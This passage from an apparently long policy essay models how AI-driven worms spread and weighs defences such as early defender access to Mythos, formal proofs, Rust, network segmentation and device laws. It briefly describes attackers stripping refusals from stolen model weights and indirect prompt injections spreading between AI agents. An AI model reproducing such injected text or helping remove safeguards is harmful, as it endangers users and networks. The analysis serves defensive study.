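If the number of infected machines doubles every two days, the epidemic formula implies that each one infects 0.35 others a day (0.693/2). The outbreak stops growing if owners clean more than 35% of infected machines each day, so that the average infection lasts less than about 2.9 days (1/0.35).

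| Average time before cleaning | Doubling time | Time to reach 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cleans | 2 days | 32 days |
| 30 days | 2.2 days | 36 days |
| 7 days | 3.4 days | 55 days |
| 4 days | 7.2 days | 116 days |
| Less than 2.9 days | None: the outbreak shrinks | Never |

The table leaves out the slowdown as targets run out. It also assumes that each new copy has the computing power it needs, which was not true in the Toronto experiment. Cleaning gains little time until it is almost fast enough to stop the worm. Cutting the average time to clean a machine from 30 days to seven delays the worm by 19 days, while cutting it from seven to four delays it by another two months.

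Administrators in 1988 would have won this race, since they removed Morris's worm from most sites within about two days. But they noticed it quickly because it overloaded their machines. A worm that used only spare processing time could go unnoticed for longer. If nobody noticed it until it had infected 1,000 machines, 20 of the 32 days would already have passed.

Cleaning infected machines within an average of 2.9 days is much harder when they are household devices. Many never receive updates, and an owner has little reason to inspect a television that still works. Suppose owners never clean a quarter of the vulnerable devices but clean the rest the moment they are infected. Only one new infection in four then lasts, so the doubling time rises from two days to eight. Faster cleaning of the other devices cannot stop the worm, which still reaches 75,000 devices in about 130 days if at least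 that many are neglected.

Even a device that receives updates may be unsafe, because some manufacturers are themselves the attackers. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Videostrong deliberately created a back door and ran the resulting network of hijacked devices for profit. The network had more than 1.3 million Android devices, according to Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026). *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (Krebs, 2025) describes another brand, sold through large American retailers, whose required software relays strangers' internet traffic through the buyer's home network.

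Google and its partners dismantled Videostrong's network in November 2026, so people other than the owners can sometimes act. Defenders can often disable such a network by seizing or blocking its control servers. They could not stop a worm this way if each copy ran its own model.

Reinfection makes a worm harder to eradicate, as administrators at the University of Utah found in 1988. If owners clean their machines after a week on average but leave the flaw unfixed, the worm levels off at about 59 per cent of vulnerable machines. If they also fix the flaw, the worm gradually runs out of targets. A worm that can choose among attacks may still reinfect a machine after one flaw is fixed, because the machine may have another.

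Faster hardware would shorten the time available. If everything the worm does took a tenth as long, it would reach 75,000 machines in a little over three days, and owners would have to clean each machine within about seven hours. But better chips don't speed up a home internet connection. If the worm spent one day of its two-day doubling time running the model and the other copying files, chips ten times as fast would cut the doubling time only to 1.1 days. The worm would then reach 75,000 machines in 18 days, and owners would have to clean each machine within 1.6 days.

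### What can one precedent show?

People remember the Morris worm because large outbreaks followed. They tend to forget alarms that came to nothing, so warnings seem more reliable in hindsight than they were. For example, if experts raise 50 alarms and 10 come true, people might remember all 10 but only 4 of the 40 false alarms. Then 10 of the 14 alarms they remember (71 per cent) came true, compared with 20 per cent of all 50.

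Some past alarms about worms are now half-forgotten. Forrester's list of earlier experimental worms includes Cabir, which spread between mobile phones in 2004, but no phone worm has since caused an outbreak on the scale of Code Red's. Nobody has released a worm as fast as the half-second one that researchers simulated in 2004.

Other warnings are hard to judge. In 2017 Healey wrote that it was "entirely" possible that by 2025 or 2030 an attack directed by a supercomputer would overwhelm every traditional defence. No such attack has happened, but 2030 is still some years away, and even if none happens by then, that would not show it was impossible.

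Reassuring forecasts can also be wrong. In 1988, Peter Norton compared computer viruses to urban legends. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and successful forecasters when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop exploits powerful enough for a major worm. The median expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. After Mythos was released to selected companies, Halstead and Righetti thought both dates looked too late. The survey had only about 20 respondents per round, but it shows how quickly a forecast about AI can go out of date.

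The lesson also depends on the choice of precedent. The 1988 worm suggests that people may leave known weaknesses open for years after a scare. The worms of 1999 to 2004 suggest that a dominant supplier can protect many machines at once by changing its defaults. WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, suggest that a shortage of powerful exploits had been holding attackers back. AI could end that shortage, so the 2017 worms may be a better guide than the more famous Morris worm to what happens when attackers gain a new ability.

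A single case like the Morris worm can disprove a general claim, such as that a bad enough scare makes people fix their machines, but it cannot show how often a demonstration leads to disaster. The evidence that defences spread slowly is stronger, because it comes from several weaknesses, different groups of owners and nearly three decades of worms. These examples are not fully independent, since many involved the same suppliers and habits. Still, they are a much better basis for predicting that many machines will remain unprotected after a fix exists than for predicting when the first large AI-driven worm will appear.

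## What could be done before a large AI-driven worm appears?

Most measures now under way would help people find flaws and write patches sooner. Fewer would get patches or safer settings onto machines whose owners do nothing, which was the slower step after 1988.

### How large is the risk?

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimated how much AI could add to the damage from worms that wipe or encrypt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. They focused on what they call "elite exploits", which work on more than 10 million machines, need no action by the victim, and let an attacker run code remotely with at least administrator rights. EternalBlue, the stolen exploit that both worms used, worked on about 400 million machines.

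They sorted possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, they estimated the chance that its members could launch such a worm within a year and the chance that at least one would be willing to:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

They then combined the classes in a way that avoids counting a year twice if two classes attack:

expected damage = [1 - (1 - p₁)(1 - p₂)...(1 - p₅)] × damage from one attack

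Suppose only two classes of attacker matter, states with p = 0.1 and lone professional hackers with p = 0.01, and an attack costs $20 billion. The chance of an attack is 10.9 per cent (1 - 0.9 × 0.99), so the expected damage is about $2.2 billion a year. If AI raises the lone hackers' p to 0.2, the chance rises to 28 per cent and the expected damage to $5.6 billion a year, an increase of $3.4 billion.

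In the GovAI scenario, a leading model lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and anyone can download the model without safeguards. Under those assumptions, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first large worm. The combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya, averaged over 2009 to 2025, was somewhat under $1 billion a year.

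Halstead and Righetti also surveyed security experts and people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They chose experts who were easy to reach. The first round had 21 respondents, including eight experts, and the second had 17, including only four experts.

| Median answer for 2026 | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, AI scenario | Forecasters, no further AI progress | Forecasters, AI scenario |
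|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Total damage from data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The dollar figures are hard to believe. Even those that assume no further AI progress are more than ten times the historical average, and Halstead and Righetti called them implausible. The more useful finding is that the respondents broadly agreed the scenario would multiply the risk.

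Much depends on how many people would release a destructive worm if they could. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 moderately skilled hackers, a quarter of whom would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. If one in 10,000 of that quarter would release such a worm in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year is 22 per cent for the smaller group and 92 per cent for the larger. Nobody knows whether one in 10,000 is right. Halstead and Righetti later wrote that their model should probably have included a separate term for the number of attackers.

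The model covers only the help AI could give to someone writing a fixed worm like NotPetya. It excludes worms that change their own attacks after release, such as the Toronto worm, so any risk from those would add to the estimate. But it also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, which raises the estimate.

The respondents' forecasts of when AI would reach this level now look conservative, because they predate Claude Mythos. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. However, none of Mythos's published exploits fully met the definition of an elite exploit. The closest gave an attacker complete control of machines running FreeBSD, but that operating system has far fewer than 10 million installations. Expert teams with large computing budgets produced these results, so a lone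 hacker might not match them.

### A head start for defenders

A developer can let defenders use a strong model before attackers can. Respondents to the GovAI survey considered giving Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of bug hunters a four-month head start, after which anyone could download the model. The median expert and the median forecaster thought this would be safer than releasing the model to everyone at once, but respondents disagreed widely about how much safer. Several doubted that four months was enough.

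The doubt seems justified. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 per cent of patches for widely used software reach users within two weeks to three months. If delivery takes three months, software companies have one month of the head start to find the flaws and write the patches. An organisation that takes 243 days to patch, the average Healey gives, would still be exposed when the head start ended. Halstead and Righetti expect stronger models to favour attackers for up to about three months after release. Defenders could start to gain after six to twelve months, as software that AI has already checked replaces older versions.

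Anthropic began a programme of this kind, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave Mythos to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and later to about 150. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

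Progress has been slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
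| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. By contrast, businesses using an Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic sells the tool and supplied both figures.

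Critics have been harsher. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 possible flaws, which makes the programme look worse than it is. The 217 are the entries marked as fixed in a public ledger, while Anthropic's total for the same date is 629. The 37,966 also include flaws that nobody had reported to maintainers, who could hardly have fixed them. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

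VulnCheck's evidence about the burden on volunteers is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic service that sends findings without an outside check. They accepted six as minor and had not yet judged the other nine. Anthropic's figure of 94 per cent valid covers only the findings that the outside firms examined, and Anthropic had sent more than 60 per cent of its reports to maintainers without that check.

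VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean most were of little use to attackers, or that defenders had fixed them first.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to judge its claims, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about Mythos, defenders had a shorter head start than it seemed, because attackers could already use the other models.

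Anthropic has since widened access. In August it began using a newer version, Mythos 5, to scan customers' code, and it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that most of these users receive the model's findings but cannot use it directly. The credits pay for more AI use, so they will relieve maintainers only if AI also takes over checking and patching flaws.

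From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days, instead of its usual 90, before it publishes the details of a serious flaw, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shorter limit puts more pressure on suppliers, but it also exposes users sooner if a volunteer maintainer misses the deadline.

AI also speeds up attackers who study patches. In one test, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Early access therefore helps get flaws fixed sooner but makes delays in installing the fixes more dangerous.

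### Safeguards on released models

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can train it to refuse hacking requests, and can also watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Respondents to the GovAI survey expected these safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Some worried that a capable group would steal the model's weights, remove its refusals and sell exploits as a service.

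Safeguards can also obstruct defenders, since a researcher testing a program and a criminal attacking it may make the same request. Anthropic checks the identity of security professionals and lets them work without some of the restrictions. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged this scheme with Glasswing in October to create three levels of access.

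In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Mythos. It later released Fable, a version with stronger protection against misuse for hacking. It temporarily suspended Fable in June after a US export-control directive.

None of this restrains an open-weight model, such as the one Guan and colleagues used, because whoever runs a copy controls it. The developer can act only before release, by testing what the model can do and deciding whether to publish the weights.

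Withholding the weights works only while every other developer of an equally capable model does the same. It is already too late to withhold the abilities the Toronto worm needed, because its model has been public since 2025. Withholding also has a drawback for defence, because an open-weight model is available to every defender, including small organisations that no early-access programme would choose. But a small organisation benefits only if it has somebody to act on what the model finds. The survey's median respondents judged safeguards safer than unrestricted release, though respondents again disagreed widely about how much safer.

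### Proofs written by AI

Programmers often look for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. If nothing crashes, this shows only that the inputs they tried were harmless. There are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs eight bytes long, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof that covers every input, much as a proof in algebra covers every number.

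Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had written them for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Google already fuzzed these libraries, and the project turned Google's tests into statements to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of the test programs finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes.

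The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per test program. That is too much for anyone to read, but people don't need to check the proofs themselves. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof, and the AI then has to try again.

If someone had tried in 1988 to prove the finger server safe, the proof would have failed at the line that called gets, because an input could be longer than the 512-byte buffer. That failure would have led a programmer to the flaw. Anthropic's project likewise found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

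This could remove a whole class of flaws from a program before anyone attacks it, which is what Ross Anderson thought defenders needed. But a proof covers only the property somebody chose to state. Sendmail's debug mode did what its programmers had written, so a proof that sendmail never misused memory would not have kept the worm out, and such proofs don't help with reused passwords either.

The October proofs also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few PCs or servers use. Compiling the same source code for another processor produces different machine instructions, which would need their own proof. And a verified library protects only the machines that run it. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning from the outset how people will adopt the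 verified versions.

### Memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. Some languages check each access while the program runs. Rust also rejects many mistakes when the programmer compiles the code, so the program runs nearly as fast as one written in C.

Anthropic's list of published flaws shows how much this could still achieve. Anthropic labels 65 of the 95 numbered flaws as memory errors. One was in Asterisk, a program that runs telephone systems, where a C routine copied text into a stack buffer without limiting the text's length. The Morris worm had exploited the same mistake in the finger server 38 years earlier. Memory errors probably make up a larger share of this list than of flaws in software generally, because many of the listed projects are written in C or the related language C++.

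Switching to a memory-safe language would not fix most of the remaining flaws. One of the two flaws that attackers are known to have used was in Ghost, a publishing program written in JavaScript, which is already memory-safe. It let a stranger insert commands into a database query. Rust doesn't rule out every memory error either, because programmers can switch off some of its checks, and often must when connecting it to C. One of the listed memory errors was in Rust code in Suricata, a program that monitors networks for intruders and combines Rust and C.

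The main obstacle has been the cost of rewriting old programs, and AI may lower it. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* cites TRACTOR, a DARPA programme to translate C into Rust, as a sign that AI can make large-scale translation practical. Galois specialises in verification, and its article argues that the next step is to prove that each translation behaves like the original. Without such a proof, a supplier would have to test the new version thoroughly, and cautious administrators would wait before installing it.

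### Separating networks and limiting agents

Dividing a network into sections limits how many machines a worm can reach, whichever attack it uses. Suppose an office has 1,000 machines in ten sections of 100, and the machines in each section can reach only five shared servers outside it. A copy of the worm can then try 104 machines instead of 999. If it can break into 5 per cent of machines, its chance of spreading beyond its section through at least one of the five servers is 23 per cent (1 - 0.95⁵).

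The Toronto worm took control of 70 per cent of the machines on its test network. At that rate, its chance of getting out of a section would be 99.8 per cent. Dividing a network therefore works much better if the machines that join the sections are well patched and few enough for an administrator to look after carefully.

Guan and colleagues also recommend "zero trust", in which a machine requires proof of identity for every request, even one from inside the same network. This removes the trust that the Morris worm exploited through rsh. A worm that has stolen a valid password can still pass the check, as NotPetya did, unless the user also has to confirm each login on another device. Both measures already exist, but they take work to set up, so the organisations with the fewest staff are likely to adopt them last.

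Safer defaults would bring the quickest gain for AI agents. OpenClaw's developers could turn on its sandbox for everyone in an update, as Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall in 2004. That would get the sandbox into use sooner than any warning to owners would. It would also annoy many owners, because a sandbox that discards its changes after each session erases what the agent has learned.

A limit on messages might be easier to accept. Suppose an agent could write to only ten new contacts a day without its owner's approval, and owners cleaned infected agents after three days on average. Each infected agent would reach about 30 others. If 2.87 per cent of them copied the text, the rate at which indirect injections succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, each infection would lead to an average of 0.86 more and the outbreak would die out. If 10 per cent copied it, each infection would lead to three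 more and the outbreak would grow despite the limit.

### Laws for connected devices

Few owners can be relied on to protect household devices, and two recent laws put the duty on manufacturers instead.

The United Kingdom has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Each device must have its own password or make the owner choose one. Manufacturers must also tell buyers how to report a flaw and how long security updates will last, but they can choose the period. The ban would have blocked Mirai's main way of infecting devices, but it does not stop a worm that exploits a software flaw in a device that no longer gets updates.

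The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers most software as well as devices. It became law in December 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. Manufacturers will also normally have to supply security updates for at least five years, installed automatically by default where that suits the product.

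These rules address the problem Anderson described, because the company that can fix a device now risks a fine if it does not. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue in Britain, and €15 million or 2.5 per cent in the European Union, whichever is greater. The EU Act largely exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, so it may not cover an agent program such as OpenClaw.

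Old devices will delay the benefit. The British ban does not change the passwords on devices already in people's homes, and the main European duties cover products already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them. If every device lasted seven years, the last British ones from before the ban would go out of use in 2031, about 15 years after Mirai, and the last European ones from before the main duties in late 2034, about 18 years after it. Devices in most other countries could still attack British and European ones in the meantime, although manufacturers who sell the same model everywhere may improve it for all their customers.

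Fines are also unlikely to deter a manufacturer that is the attacker, as Videostrong was. Customs officers and online shops would have to keep such products out, which they could do only after someone discovered what the devices were doing.
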